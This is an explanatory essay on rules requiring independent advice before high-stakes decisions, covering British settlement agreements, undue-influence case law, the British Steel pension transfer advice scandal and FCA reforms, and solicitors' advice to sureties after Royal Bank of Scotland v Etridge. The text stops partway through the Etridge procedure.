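# Mandated independent advice before high-stakes personal decisions

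## What it means to require independent advice, and the problem it answers

In Britain, an employer may offer a worker money in exchange for a promise not to sue. A worker who signs such a deal, called a settlement agreement, gives up the right to take a claim, such as one for unfair dismissal, to an employment tribunal. *Using settlement agreements*, guidance from Acas, the public body that helps to resolve workplace disputes, lists the conditions for the deal to be binding. Among other things, the agreement must be in writing, it must relate to a specific claim, and the worker must get advice from "a relevant independent adviser". The adviser can be a lawyer or an authorised trade union official, but Acas rules out anyone who works for the employer or acts on its behalf.

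The lawyer or union official in this example is a mandated adviser, a separate person whom a rule requires the decision-maker to consult before acting. Similar rules cover giving up a guaranteed pension, guaranteeing a partner's debts, signing a prenuptial agreement and some medical decisions.

The worry behind all of them is much the same. The employer has probably handled many settlements and the worker none. The employer has practice at making the offer sound generous, and it gains if the worker says yes. This makes it the interested party, meaning whoever benefits when the person goes ahead. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, describe the same position for someone shopping for a mortgage or hearing from a doctor that they need prostate surgery. The choice is new to one side and routine for the other, and the experienced side has interests of its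 own. Giving the novice more facts solves only part of the problem. Someone with all the facts can still agree to a bad deal because they trust the other side, fear it, or can't out-argue it.

### Where the idea comes from

The law on independent advice is much older than employment tribunals. It comes from equity, the body of rules that English judges developed to correct unfair results of the ordinary law. Under equity's doctrine of undue influence, a court can set aside a transaction if pressure or abuse of trust meant that consent was not free. *Allcard v Skinner* (1887) remains a leading case.

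*Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) describes how Miss Allcard, at 26, was introduced by her priest to an Anglican sisterhood, the Sisters of the Poor. She joined in 1870, took vows of poverty and obedience, and over the next few years gave thousands of pounds of her inheritance to the superior, Miss Skinner, who used it for the order's charitable work. A rule of the order forbade sisters to consult outsiders without the superior's permission. Miss Allcard left in 1879 and sued in 1885 to get her money back.

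Nobody had bullied or cheated her. Lord Justice Lindley, one of the three appeal judges whose opinions appear in legalguide.ie's *Undue Influence Remedies*, went through the evidence and found no deception, no pressure beyond that of the vows and rules themselves, and no sign that Miss Skinner had kept a farthing for herself. What turned the scale for him was the rule against consulting outsiders. The gifts could not stand, he held, without proof that Miss Allcard could have obtained independent advice and knew that she could. He doubted that even this would have been enough unless she was also free to act on what she heard. The trial judge had relied partly on the fact that her brother, a barrister, had advised her. Lord Justice Cotton answered that advice from before she joined would not settle the matter, because the question was whether she was free when she signed the transfer. (She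 lost all the same. A majority of the court held that she had waited too long after leaving.)

Lindley said in his judgment that equity protects people from being "victimised by other people", not from "their own folly". Lord Justice Bowen thought Miss Allcard had every right to give her property away, but that the requirement of outside advice was "a fetter placed upon the conscience of the recipient". So from early on, the recipient needed the giver to have had independent advice in order to keep what it had received.

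In a letter published in The Spectator that July under the heading *Allcard v. Skinner*, a correspondent read the decision as resting on the difference between persuasion and command. If that is right, the Victorian doctrine was fairly narrow. Most interested parties today, such as pension salesmen, can only persuade, because they have no vow of obedience to invoke. Legislators who make advice compulsory for everyone in a given position have gone well beyond what Lindley and Bowen were prepared to do.

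After *Allcard*, anyone about to receive a large gift had a reason to send the giver to a lawyer first, but it was less clear whether any lawyer would do. In April 1922 a widow named Inche Noriah signed a deed of gift in favour of her nephew by marriage. In the judgment, printed by Supreme Today as *Inche Noriah binte Mohamed Tahir v Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1928), the Lord Chancellor, Lord Hailsham, described her as wholly illiterate and of great age. The trial judge set the gift aside, an appeal court restored it, and the case went from the Straits Settlements, then a British colony, to the Privy Council in London.

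A solicitor had seen her and was satisfied that she understood the deed and was entering into it freely. The summary of *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* explains that he had not asked enough to discover that she was giving away almost everything she owned, and that he never told her she could do better by leaving the property in a will. A will would have let her keep the property while she lived, and she could have changed it. The gift failed. According to the case note *Fiduciary Relationships*, the adviser must know all the relevant circumstances and give the advice that a competent and honest adviser would give "if acting solely in the interest" of the giver. Lord Hailsham added that independent legal advice was the most obvious way to prove free will, but not the only one.

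This test, reported in 1929, shifted attention from whether a meeting took place to what happened in it. English judges still apply it. In a later case, reported in Estates Gazette as *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, the court said that involving a solicitor did not guarantee protection and that the advice had to be effective enough to give the person real independence of judgment.

### How much the adviser has to do

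A rule can require an adviser to inform the person by explaining the step and its consequences, to recommend whether to take it, or to decide whether to approve it. In the third case, the step cannot go ahead without the adviser's agreement.

Judges have disagreed about how much independent advice requires. In *Powell v Powell* (1900), a stepmother had put strong moral pressure on a young woman who had just turned 21. Mr Justice Farwell held that explaining the papers to the young woman was no use if she was too much under her stepmother's influence to decide for herself. Eleven years later, in *Re Coomber, Coomber v Coomber*, Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton required less. He said that someone independent should clearly explain the nature and consequences of the act to the person, and that competent adults may then decide for themselves, without the adviser's "independent and competent approval".

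In *Reconsidering Independent Advice*, Maher and Puttick (2020) ask whether the advice is meant to make the person understand the transaction or to free them from influence, and whether it is enough that the other party reasonably believed the advice had worked. An explanation helps someone who doesn't understand the transaction, but it does little for someone who understands it and is signing because a dominant relative wants it. In that case, the adviser must also address whether the transaction is wise. On their account, when the recipient is also the person who applied the influence, the advice must actually have freed the giver from it.

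Even the best advice is limited when the pressure on a person comes from a lack of options, because of a threat or because they are nearly broke. An adviser can describe the options and occasionally mention one the person had overlooked, but can rarely create a new one.

### Four other ways to guard against a bad yes

Legislators have alternatives to requiring advice, and they often combine them. The most common is mandated disclosure, which requires the interested party to provide information. Under the US Truth in Lending Act of 1968, lenders must state their interest rates and fees. A cooling-off or waiting period only gives people more time to decide. Acas uses 10 days as its starting point for considering a settlement offer, and longer for someone who needs, for example, a sign language interpreter to get advice.

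An outright ban removes the choice. American credit-card reforms, for example, took away some options that had often ended badly for borrowers (Ben-Shahar and Schneider). Requiring court approval leaves the option open, but only if a judge agrees. In England, someone who manages another person's money under a lasting power of attorney may make only modest gifts from it, on customary occasions or to charity. For anything larger, the attorney must apply to the Court of Protection, as Rushton (2026) explains in *Gary Alexander MacDougall v Lloyd Philip Thomas & Ors*.

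Disclosure is the cheapest of the four and the obvious alternative to advice. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, found several hundred disclosure mandates in the statutes of three American states. They then surveyed the research on whether such mandates work and concluded that they generally don't. Some of their reasons apply even to a single form. A complete account of a complex loan is too long and technical for most borrowers, and a short one leaves out what some of them need. They call this the overload problem.

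The accumulation of disclosures is a separate problem, and probably harder to fix. The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), the two professors' summary of their book, describes how a US regulator redesigned its mortgage form and got good results in laboratory tests. But at a real closing, the redesigned form is one of at least 50 that the borrower receives, which can easily total more than a hundred pages. No single agency has the power to shrink the stack.

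Disclosures also help educated people more than poor people, who tend to face harder problems.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that critics of disclosure overreach and pass over many settings where it does seem to work. The critics themselves concede that simple signals can help, such as the hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants. Their argument is strongest for complex, rare decisions, which include most of the steps for which legislators require advice.

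Ben-Shahar and Schneider suggest that people facing such a decision want "not data, but help, advice". Unlike a form, an adviser can ask questions and discover that the client is about to give away nearly everything, which the solicitor in *Inche Noriah* failed to discover. The adviser can also leave out the forty-nine points that don't matter to this client and, unlike the author of a disclosure, is supposed to have no stake in what the client decides.

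But the two professors are describing advice that people seek out, so this is not quite an argument for compulsion. They also say the help must be expert and truly in the client's service, which is not easy to assure. If a mandated adviser just reads a standard explanation aloud and collects a signature, the requirement only adds one more form to the existing fifty.

### Five features that separate one rule from another

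Whether a rule meets that condition depends largely on its design. Five features matter most, and the settlement agreement illustrates each of them.

1. Who chooses the adviser. Here the worker does, from several kinds of qualified people. Under other rules the interested party makes the choice, or supplies the name.
2. Who pays. Citizens Advice's *Making a settlement agreement with your employer* says that the employer usually does. An adviser who depends on the interested party for fees, or who earns nothing unless the deal goes through, has a reason to be agreeable.
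3. Whether the adviser informs, recommends or approves. Acas requires advice on the "terms and effect" of the agreement, including its effect on the worker's ability to bring the claim. That is informing. The adviser need not say whether the offer is a good one, though a conscientious adviser might.
4. What follows from disagreement. Here, nothing: a worker who hears that the offer is poor can sign it anyway, and the agreement binds. Elsewhere a negative opinion can stop the step, or weaken the interested party's position in court later. The old cases conflict. *Fiduciary Relationships* reads *Inche Noriah* as saying that advice may count even if the person did not follow it, while Maher and Puttick cite authority that a warning which the giver ignored does not save the gift.
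5. Whom the certificate protects. Advisers often sign a certificate of advice, a statement that the advice took place, on which the interested party can rely. The employer pays for the worker's lawyer because, as Citizens Advice notes, a worker who signs without advice can still go to a tribunal. The advice serves the worker, and proof of the advice serves the employer.

The fifth feature is more complicated when the influence comes from someone other than the party who relies on the document, as when a husband presses his wife to guarantee his debts to a bank. Maher and Puttick observe that advice then protects both the wife from her husband's influence and the bank from losing its guarantee. A bank that wants only to protect its guarantee has little reason to care how good the advice was.

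### The objection to compelling everyone

Compulsory advice takes time and money from everybody the rule covers, including those who need no help. Even an employment lawyer who leaves a job must find an adviser. Courts of equity avoided most of this burden by intervening selectively. Lindley would not have set aside a small gift merely because the giver had no advice. The recipient had to justify a gift only when it was too large for friendship, charity or other ordinary motives to explain. The position is roughly the same today. Rushton accepted in May 2026 that a court is very likely to presume undue influence where a gift is that large, the parties had a relationship of trust, and nobody independent gave advice. A rule that covers every transaction of a certain type gives more certainty beforehand, but it sends many more people to advisers they don't need.

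The usual reply is that the people who most need advice seldom look for it, so a voluntary system mostly serves the cautious. Miss Allcard, a Victorian nun, is an example. Lindley found that she gave her property away "without seriously thinking of the consequences to herself", and that it never occurred to her that she might one day want to leave. She was therefore unlikely to see a solicitor, even without the rule against consulting outsiders. One case can't show how common this is, but the explanation is plausible, since trusting the interested party makes a second opinion seem unnecessary.

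Whether advice should be compulsory depends roughly on four quantities: the cost of the advice per person (*c*), the share of people who are about to make a serious mistake (*p*), the loss each of them would suffer (*L*), and the share of those people whom the advice stops (*q*). Compulsion pays for itself when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. With invented figures, if the advice costs £500 and one person in fifty is about to make a £50,000 mistake, the adviser has to stop half of those people for the rule to break even. That share has to be higher if the adviser also wrongly talks people out of good deals.

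The usual reply concerns *p*, because it implies that a voluntary system misses many of the people who are about to make a mistake. The value of *q* is more doubtful. Lord Justice Millett, in a 1997 judgment that Maher and Puttick discuss, recognised that the influence that made someone want to sign may also make them disregard the advice. People who would never have gone to an adviser unprompted may also be hard to advise.

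## British Steel pension transfers: compulsory advice that was often unsuitable

From 2015, British law required people to take financial advice before leaving a defined-benefit pension, which pays a guaranteed income for life. This sent tens of thousands of people a year to advisers. In *Pension transfer advice* (2019), a consultation paper on how advisers charge, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, said it expected many of them to see the advice as a "grudge purchase", something they would rather not pay for. If people who are required to see an adviser are hard to advise, there should be evidence of it in these transfers.

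### What a member gives up

A defined-benefit pension is usually based on the member's salary and years of service. It rises with inflation and normally continues for a surviving spouse. If the scheme's investments do badly, or the member lives to 100, the scheme still has to pay the pension.

A member who transfers swaps all this for a lump sum, the transfer value, which goes into a defined-contribution pension, a pot of investments in the member's own name. How much it pays depends on markets, charges and how long the member needs it to last. The member can't reverse the transfer.

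In return, the member gets flexibility. Reforms in 2015, known as the pension freedoms, let people draw on defined-contribution pots much more freely, but members of defined-benefit schemes have to transfer out to use these freedoms. Transferring can be sensible for someone who is seriously ill and won't live to collect much of the pension, or for a wealthy person planning what to leave to their children. The FCA thinks most people should stay in their defined-benefit scheme.

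Ministers foresaw that some members would leave their schemes against their own interests, so section 48 of the Pension Schemes Act 2015 makes advice compulsory. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022), a member whose benefits are worth more than £30,000 must take advice from a regulated adviser before transferring out. The scheme's trustees must check that the member has taken advice.

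The adviser must recommend whether to transfer, which is more than a lawyer has to do in a settlement agreement, but can't block the transfer. The law allows a client to go ahead against a recommendation to stay in the scheme, and financial firms call someone who does this an "insistent client".

### Time to Choose

The British Steel Pension Scheme had more than 120,000 members and about £13.3 billion of assets. Its sponsor, Tata Steel UK, was in financial difficulty, and in August 2017 The Pensions Regulator approved the company's request to separate from the scheme. Members could move to a new scheme, which kept the benefits they had built up but offered smaller future increases. Or they could stay in the old one as it entered the Pension Protection Fund, which protects members of failed employers' pension schemes but typically pays somewhat less.

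The window for deciding, called "Time to Choose", ran from 1 October to 22 December 2017. About 44,000 members who had stopped building up benefits but had not yet started drawing a pension could also transfer out altogether if their paperwork was in by 16 February 2018.

The sums were large for people with little experience of financial advice. The average transfer value was £365,000, and some exceeded £1 million. National Audit Office interviewees stressed that many members also distrusted the company and didn't want to leave their savings with anything connected to it. Members were free to choose their advisers, but some advisers sought them out. The Complaints Commissioner (2026), an independent official who reviews complaints about the FCA, describes "factory-gating" in Port Talbot in September 2017, when advisers turned up uninvited near the steelworkers' workplace or at meetings about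 the scheme. The FCA heard about this but took no action, on the grounds that the reports were vague and named no regulated firm.

The FCA says it first received "actionable intelligence" on 7 and 8 November, from a conference of financial planners in Birmingham. It then held seminars for advisers and, in December, helped the trustees send a warning letter to around 12,000 members who had asked for a transfer quotation. On 16 January 2018, after the window had closed and advisers had given most of their advice, it wrote to every firm with permission to advise on transfers.

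From April 2017 onwards, 7,834 members transferred out. The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) reports that around 7,700 did so after taking advice, and estimates that 46% of the advice was unsuitable.

### How the FCA judged suitability

"Unsuitable" is a technical verdict on the advice, whether or not the client lost money. Since 2007, a transfer has been presumed unsuitable under the FCA's rules unless the firm can clearly show that it is in the client's best interests (FCA, 2026). The adviser has to find out, among other things, how the client plans to use the money and how well the client understands the risk of giving up a guarantee.

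Reviewers read the firm's file on each client and grade the advice suitable, unsuitable, or unclear if the file holds too little information to tell. A 2014 FCA review of employer-led transfers had already found the typical faults. Advisers used generic templates, ignored tax, and barely tested how much loss a client could bear. They also relied too heavily on the "critical yield", the investment return the new pot would need to match the old pension.

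The National Audit Office reported in 2022 that the FCA had found the advice unsuitable in 47% of the British Steel files it reviewed, and its suitability unclear in another 32%. Reviewers found the advice suitable in only about a fifth of the files. Across the wider transfer market, the FCA had found 17% of advice unsuitable.

The FCA now says that 54% of the British Steel advice was suitable. It got this figure by subtracting the 46% rated unsuitable, so it presumably counts most of the unclear cases as suitable. A later review suggests the figure is plausible. When the FCA made firms re-examine their own advice, they rated 49.4% of it unsuitable and 49.1% suitable, though they had an incentive to rate it favourably. On any of these counts, roughly half the steelworkers who transferred had paid for unsuitable advice.

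### What an adviser earned for saying yes

Most advisers worked under contingent charging, which means that clients who did not transfer paid far less than those who did, and often nothing. The FCA reported in 2019 that such firms charged 2% to 3% of the transfer value. On the average British Steel transfer of £365,000, that would be £7,300 to £10,950.

For example, a firm that advises ten clients with £350,000 each, and charges 2.5% (£8,750) only to those who transfer, would earn £17,500 if two transferred and £61,250 if seven did. In the first case, it would be paid nothing for advising the other eight. Flat fees typically ran from £2,500 to £3,500, and a firm charging all ten clients £3,000 would earn £30,000 whatever it recommended. The first firm would earn more than that if at least four clients transferred.

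Transfers also gave advisers a continuing income, because many clients kept paying them to look after the new pot, sometimes through a retirement of 20 or 30 years. An illustrative charge of 0.5% a year on a £350,000 pot would bring the adviser £1,750 annually, or about £44,000 over 25 years, even if the pot never grew. Many respondents to the FCA's consultation thought this a bigger conflict of interest than the initial fee.

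The British Steel advisers themselves stood to gain, whereas in the previous section's examples the person who stood to gain was someone else, such as an employer, a nephew or a religious superior. The other party to the transaction did not pay them directly, unlike in Maryland, where the buyers of injury settlements paid the advisers. Section 48 required people to consult a persuasive expert who profited if they gave up their guarantee.

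The FCA collected figures from the whole market, which it reported in its policy statement *Pension transfer advice* (2020). Between April 2015 and September 2018, advisers recommended a transfer to 162,047 of the nearly 235,000 members they advised, or 69%. Some 60% of the nearly 2,500 firms recommended it to at least three-quarters of their clients. The FCA found these rates worryingly high because it thought most people should not transfer. It estimated the harm from unsuitable advice at £1.6 billion to £2 billion a year, but this assumes that advice across the whole market was as bad as at the higher-risk firms whose files it had read, so the estimate may well be too high.

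The same figures suggest that people don't simply ignore advice they are forced to take. Over 170,000 members transferred, including just over 9,500 "insistent clients" who did so against advice. Those clients were only about 13% of the roughly 73,000 people told to stay, while nearly everyone advised to transfer did so. The 13% may be too low, since clients told to stay could look for another adviser who would recommend a transfer, and many of those advised to transfer had wanted to from the start. Still, the share of people whom good advice could stop from transferring looks fairly large, which makes it worse that so much of the advice was unsuitable.

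Whether contingent charging caused the bad advice is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The FCA tried to test this but couldn't, because nearly all firms charged this way and it had no good comparison group. It also found unsuitable advice under every charging model, and some firms that claimed to charge flat fees never collected them from clients who didn't transfer. Opponents of a ban cited this lack of proof. MPs on the Work and Pensions Committee responded that nobody had sent them compelling evidence that contingent charging did not lead some advisers to give bad advice. The committee's position seems more reasonable, given how much advisers earned when a client transferred and the FCA's own view that most clients should have been advised not to.

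### What the Complaints Commissioner found

A group of 189 former members complained that the FCA had been slow to protect them. In the final report of 26 March 2026, the Complaints Commissioner accepted that the advisers were the main cause of the losses, but found that the FCA contributed. The Commissioner upheld the first of three complaints, that the FCA was "consistently behind the curve" in foreseeing the bad advice and acting against it.

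The Complaints Commissioner found that the FCA had recognised the risk of contingent charging but left the practice in place until October 2020. Higher qualification requirements for transfer specialists also took effect only then.

Insurance was another weakness. Advice firms must hold professional indemnity insurance, which covers compensation for clients they have advised badly. Some firms wrongly believed they could do without it if they held the minimum capital, and the FCA had no effective system for checking that firms were insured. Most of the firms were small, and one bad transfer could create a liability far larger than a firm's capital. Yet there was no limit on how many transfers a firm could take on.

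During Time to Choose, the FCA did not know which firms were advising steelworkers. Only five of the estimated 369 firms involved were large enough to have regular contact with the regulator. The FCA's knowledge of the market came mostly from small samples of files. It rated the advice as suitable in 35% of 29 files from four firms in 2015–16, and in 39% of 71 files from nine firms in the next round.

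The Commissioner did not uphold the other two complaints, which concerned enforcement and compensation. On enforcement, the Commissioner thought the FCA had acted reasonably towards two named firms, but could not judge its wider record because the FCA had never assessed it. On compensation, the calculation method fell outside the Commissioner's powers, and nobody could show that the FCA had unreasonably rejected a well-developed alternative. The report recommends no further payments.

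The FCA rejected the main finding the same day. It said its rules were appropriate, that firms were responsible for following them, and that the Commissioner was judging with hindsight. It denied that the insurance rules were unclear and pointed out that it can't force insurers to offer cover. It accepted that regulators had shared data poorly. It said that banning contingent charging needed a statutory consultation and a cost-benefit analysis, and that a sudden ban might have left steelworkers with no adviser.

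That last argument has some force, since section 48 would have prevented members who could not find an adviser from transferring. But it explains only part of the delay. The FCA began consulting on a ban in July 2019, and the ban took effect 15 months later. At that pace, a consultation started at the end of the first file review in March 2016 would have produced a ban before Time to Choose opened. The FCA could fairly reply that 29 files were weak grounds for banning the market's main way of charging.

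The FCA could have sent its January 2018 letter in September 2017. It already knew which firms had permission to advise on transfers, and it could write to them without a consultation or help from the trustees or The Pensions Regulator.

### Compensation, and why so many people got nothing

At first the FCA relied on members to complain, but by early 2022 only about a quarter of those who had transferred on advice had complained. Many didn't know that their advice was bad. Others were reluctant to accuse the person who gave it, and one told an FCA survey that complaining would create "an awkward position with my adviser". These clients trusted their adviser and didn't want to cross them, which is roughly the situation that independent advice is supposed to get people out of.

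From February 2023, a compulsory redress scheme required firms to review their British Steel advice whether or not anyone had complained. Clients of firms that have gone bust claim instead from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which levies the rest of the industry. The table shows the results by route, as the FCA reported them in September 2024.

| Route | Cases | Money offered |
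|---|---|---|
| Review by an independent expert | 262 reviewed, 166 unsuitable | £19.3m to 119 people |
| Financial Ombudsman Service, before the scheme | just under 1,500 complaints | at least £8.4m |
| FSCS, before the scheme | 1,768 claims, 1,257 upheld | £69.7m |
| Redress scheme, to April 2024 | 2,186 reviewed by firms, 1,079 unsuitable | £8.7m to 360 people (including FSCS offers) |

The total is about £106 million for 1,870 people. Another 1,744 received unsuitable advice but got no offer. The Commissioner calculates that about 350 more may never have claimed.

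Later claimants were offered much less compensation than earlier ones. Offers averaged about £162,000 after the independent expert's review, but about £24,000 under the redress scheme. Under the scheme, 70% of people who had received unsuitable advice were due nothing.

Compensation for unsuitable advice depends on annuity prices when it is calculated. The firm that gave the advice works out what it would cost today to buy an annuity, a guaranteed income for life, that matches the pension the member gave up. It then subtracts the current value of the member's pot and pays any difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that in 2021 the annuity costs £420,000 and the pot holds £370,000. The member gets £50,000. After interest rates rise in 2022, the same annuity costs £320,000. Even if the pot has shrunk to £340,000, the member gets nothing, although the advice was just as bad.

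The FCA defends the compensation scheme as close to what a court would award, and says it aims to put people back where they would have been. The Commissioner thinks the FCA should not have described the scheme that way. Many members were too young to buy an annuity when they received the money, so they still bear a risk their old pension protected them from, that annuities will be more expensive when they retire. Some members will end up better off than they would have been and others worse off, but nobody can yet say which.

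Some members allege that firms delayed their calculations to profit from the fall in annuity costs. The Financial Ombudsman Service told the FCA that it had no evidence of this. The Commissioner saw evidence of very long delays for which firms gave no valid reason, and the FCA has agreed to look at individual cases.

Limits on FSCS payments cut compensation further. If the firm collapsed before April 2019, the most the FSCS will pay is £50,000. For later collapses the limit is £85,000. According to the National Audit Office, the average loss on the British Steel claims the FSCS had resolved by early 2022 was £82,600, and one loss reached £489,000. The caps had cost members £18 million by then. If the firms had held more insurance, fewer would have failed and fewer payments would have been capped.

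By September 2024, the FCA had opened about 30 investigations into advisers and imposed 15 bans. Some of the bans and fines were under appeal.

### The 2020 ban and the price of advice

Since 1 October 2020 a firm has had to charge the same amount in pounds whether it recommends transferring or staying. The rule covers the cost of arranging the transfer and choosing new investments, and it applies across both firms when one advises on the transfer and another on where to invest the money. Otherwise firms could recover a fee that depends on the transfer through another charge or another firm. For the same reason, a firm may not charge a token sum and recover the rest later, and must charge at least what it would for ordinary investment advice on the same amount.

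Two exceptions cover people who are likely to gain from a transfer and may be unable to pay up front. One is for serious ill health, which the 2019 proposals defined as a medical condition likely to cause the client's death before 75. The other is for serious financial hardship, such as being unable to keep up with the mortgage. Advisers may still make these clients' fees conditional on a transfer, but may not charge them more than other clients. The FCA considered a further exception for members of schemes being restructured, which would have included the steelworkers, but rejected it on the grounds that these members in particular should not be exposed to a conflict of interest.

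The FCA also created a cheaper product called abridged advice. The adviser can either recommend staying in the scheme or say that they can't tell whether a transfer would be suitable without giving full advice. Under the FCA's *Abridged advice on pension transfers and pension conversions* (2023), a firm may not arrange a transfer on abridged advice alone. A client can therefore get a recommendation to transfer only by paying for full advice.

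Since the ban on contingent charging, clients who decide not to transfer also pay for advice, which was often free to them before. Clients who transfer can expect a bill nearer £3,000 than £10,000, if flat fees stay in their old range. In the Actuarial Post's *Industry comment on the FCA banning contingent charging*, Steve Webb, a former pensions minister then at the insurer Royal London, warned that a ban would require new ways to make advice affordable, if necessary by letting people pay for it from the pension itself.

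The FCA expected the ban to lead fewer firms to offer the advice and fewer people to take it. It estimated that two out of three people who gave up on advice would have been unsuited to a transfer. It thought the remaining third would have gained from one, but would suffer no material harm by keeping a good pension. The market was also shrinking for other reasons. Insurers had raised their prices or stopped covering transfer advice, and by March 2022 at least 44 firms had withdrawn after FCA interventions, so it would be hard to say how much of any later shortage the ban caused.

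On the break-even calculation from the previous section, compulsory advice can be worth £3,000 a person. If a bad transfer costs £82,600, the average loss in those early FSCS claims, the advice pays for itself when it prevents about one such transfer for every 28 people advised. An honest adviser should manage that easily, because most people in this market ought to stay in their scheme. But the advice isn't worth any fee if the adviser talks more people into bad transfers than out of them.

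The ban removes only part of the incentive to recommend a transfer, because firms can still charge for managing a client's pension pot if the client transfers, but not if the client stays. The FCA responded by requiring advisers to consider the client's workplace pension first, where there is less need for continuing advice, and to explain why any alternative would be better. Firms also may not charge more for managing transferred money than for managing other money.

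Some respondents predicted a different side effect, an increase in insistent clients, because people who had paid thousands of pounds for advice would feel entitled to their transfer. The FCA thought this possible and said it would monitor the number of such clients.

### The rules of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the FCA published final rules that make it easier for firms to give limited-scope advice (FCA, *PS26/27*, 2026). A firm will be able to make a recommendation for one specific need without assessing the client's whole financial position (Professional Pensions, *FCA launches limited scope advice framework*, 2026). The rules take effect on 2 June 2027 (Wraight, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*, 2026).

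The rules do not end compulsory advice on transfers, because an Act of Parliament requires it and the FCA cannot repeal an Act. Simplified advice would also suit a transfer badly. Transact's *FCA CP26/10*, an investment platform's summary of the consultation that led to the rules, says this advice is meant for straightforward transactions, such as starting to pay into a workplace pension. Whether to give up a guaranteed income depends on the client's health, family, other savings and tolerance for risk, so an adviser can hardly ignore most of the client's circumstances.

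However, the way regulators judge suitability may change. Insurers told Corporate Adviser that the consultation shifted the focus from whether advisers had followed a process to whether their judgement could be defended in hindsight. The magazine singled out pension transfers as an area where this would matter. Good records might then protect a firm less than they do now. Insurers who expect this will probably charge more for cover, and clients who need advice before they can transfer would end up paying for it.

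## Guaranteeing a partner's debts: legal advice after Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge

Parliament wrote section 48 to protect pension members. The rule that a wife should get a solicitor's advice before she guarantees her husband's debts is also meant to protect her, but lenders follow it mainly to protect themselves. If her husband has bullied or misled her into signing, a court may refuse to let the lender take her home. Evidence that a solicitor advised her is the lender's best defence.

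Someone who guarantees another person's debt, or offers their home as security for it, is a surety. No statute requires sureties to take advice. Judges developed the requirement from the old law of undue influence, mainly in *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1994) and *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A lender that ignores these decisions commits no offence, but it may be unable to enforce its security.

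The judges usually write about husbands and wives because most of the cases involve them, but the same rules cover a husband who guarantees his wife's debts, unmarried couples, and relationships outside the family. In one 1990s case, a junior employee gave an unlimited guarantee of her employer's overdraft and a second mortgage over her flat, though she owned no shares in the company.

### Actual and presumed undue influence

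A wife can prove actual undue influence with evidence of her husband's conduct, such as threats. Pressure inside a marriage often leaves no such evidence, so she can instead rely on presumed undue influence. For this she must show that she trusted her husband with their financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. Unless he then produces evidence that she acted freely, she will normally succeed.

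"Presumed" undue influence is a slightly misleading term, because the judge is only inferring the influence from the evidence. In some relationships, such as parent and child or doctor and patient, a court will always assume that one person has influence over the other, but it does not assume this in marriage.

The need for an explanation comes from Lindley's test in *Allcard*, which asks whether ordinary motives could account for the gift. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion in *Etridge*, thought they usually could account for a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts. Although on paper she takes on a large liability and gets nothing for it, she has her own reasons to want the business to survive if it pays the family's bills. He was also prepared to forgive a husband some exaggeration about the firm's prospects, but was much less forgiving of one who describes the deal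 inaccurately, or who makes the decision for both of them and puts his own interests first.

A wife who can't prove some wrong by her husband has no defence against the lender, however careless the lender was. Mrs Etridge lost because the trial judge found no actual undue influence and she had not shown that any misstatement led her to sign. The quality of her legal advice therefore did not matter.

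### Why a lender can lose its security

In *Allcard* and *Inche Noriah*, the person who had the influence also received the gift. A guarantee involves a third party, the lender, which may not know how a husband got his wife's signature. Traditionally, a court would release the wife only if the lender knew of his misconduct, and lenders seldom did.

*O'Brien* changed this. Mr O'Brien wanted a bank to extend his company's overdraft, with a second mortgage on the family home as security. He told his wife that the mortgage was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks. She signed without reading it. When the overdraft passed £154,000, the bank tried to enforce the mortgage in full. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a wife who guarantees her husband's debts gets no obvious benefit, and that husbands in this position quite often mislead or pressure their wives. These two facts put the lender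 on inquiry, meaning it knew enough that it had to guard against this risk. Because the bank had taken no reasonable steps to do so, the court treated it as if it knew what Mr O'Brien had told his wife. The bank could recover only £60,000 from the mortgage.

The problem was common. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) and other appeals*, an imagined feminist judgment in the later case, Auchmuty notes that Browne-Wilkinson had counted eleven decisions on the subject in eight years.

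He suggested that in future a bank official should meet the wife without her husband, tell her how much she might owe, warn her of the risk and urge her to see a lawyer. Banks did not hold these meetings because they feared customers would later claim that the official had made promises, such as that the bank would keep supporting the business. They kept asking for a letter in which a solicitor confirmed having explained the documents.

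The eight appeals that the House of Lords heard together in *Etridge* showed how unreliable some of these letters were. Mrs Wallace said she spent three or four minutes in the office of the bank's solicitor and signed where he told her to. In Mrs Harris's case, the bank asked her husband's solicitors to confirm that she had received independent advice. Their reply did not confirm this, and the bank took about nine months to notice. When it asked again, a partner at the firm remarked, "I do not think that independent legal advice was given." Mrs Moore said she had signed a blank application form, on which her husband filled in the name of a solicitor she had never instructed. Lower courts had ruled against all three women without a trial, but the Lords allowed their appeals.

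### What the lender and the solicitor must do

Lord Nicholls set out a procedure for lenders that would rather rely on a solicitor than hold the meeting themselves.

1. The lender works out whether it is on inquiry. It is whenever the surety's relationship with the borrower is not a commercial one. The lender doesn't have to find out how much this wife trusts this husband. If she guarantees the debts of a company, the lender is on inquiry even if she is a director or owns half the shares, because shareholdings don't reliably show who runs a business.
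2. The lender writes to the wife directly. It tells her that it needs written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, and that the purpose is to stop her from later disputing that the documents bind her. It asks her to name a solicitor. She may choose her husband's, but the lender should ask whether she would prefer someone else. It must wait for her answer before going ahead.
3. The lender sends the solicitor the financial facts. These normally include the purpose of the loan, its amount and terms, what the husband already owes, his overdraft limit, and a copy of any written application he made. He has to consent to this, and if he refuses, the loan can't proceed. A lender that suspects he has misled or pressured her must pass on its reasons.
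4. The solicitor meets the wife face to face, without her husband, and advises her in plain language.
5. If she agrees, the solicitor sends the lender a certificate of advice.

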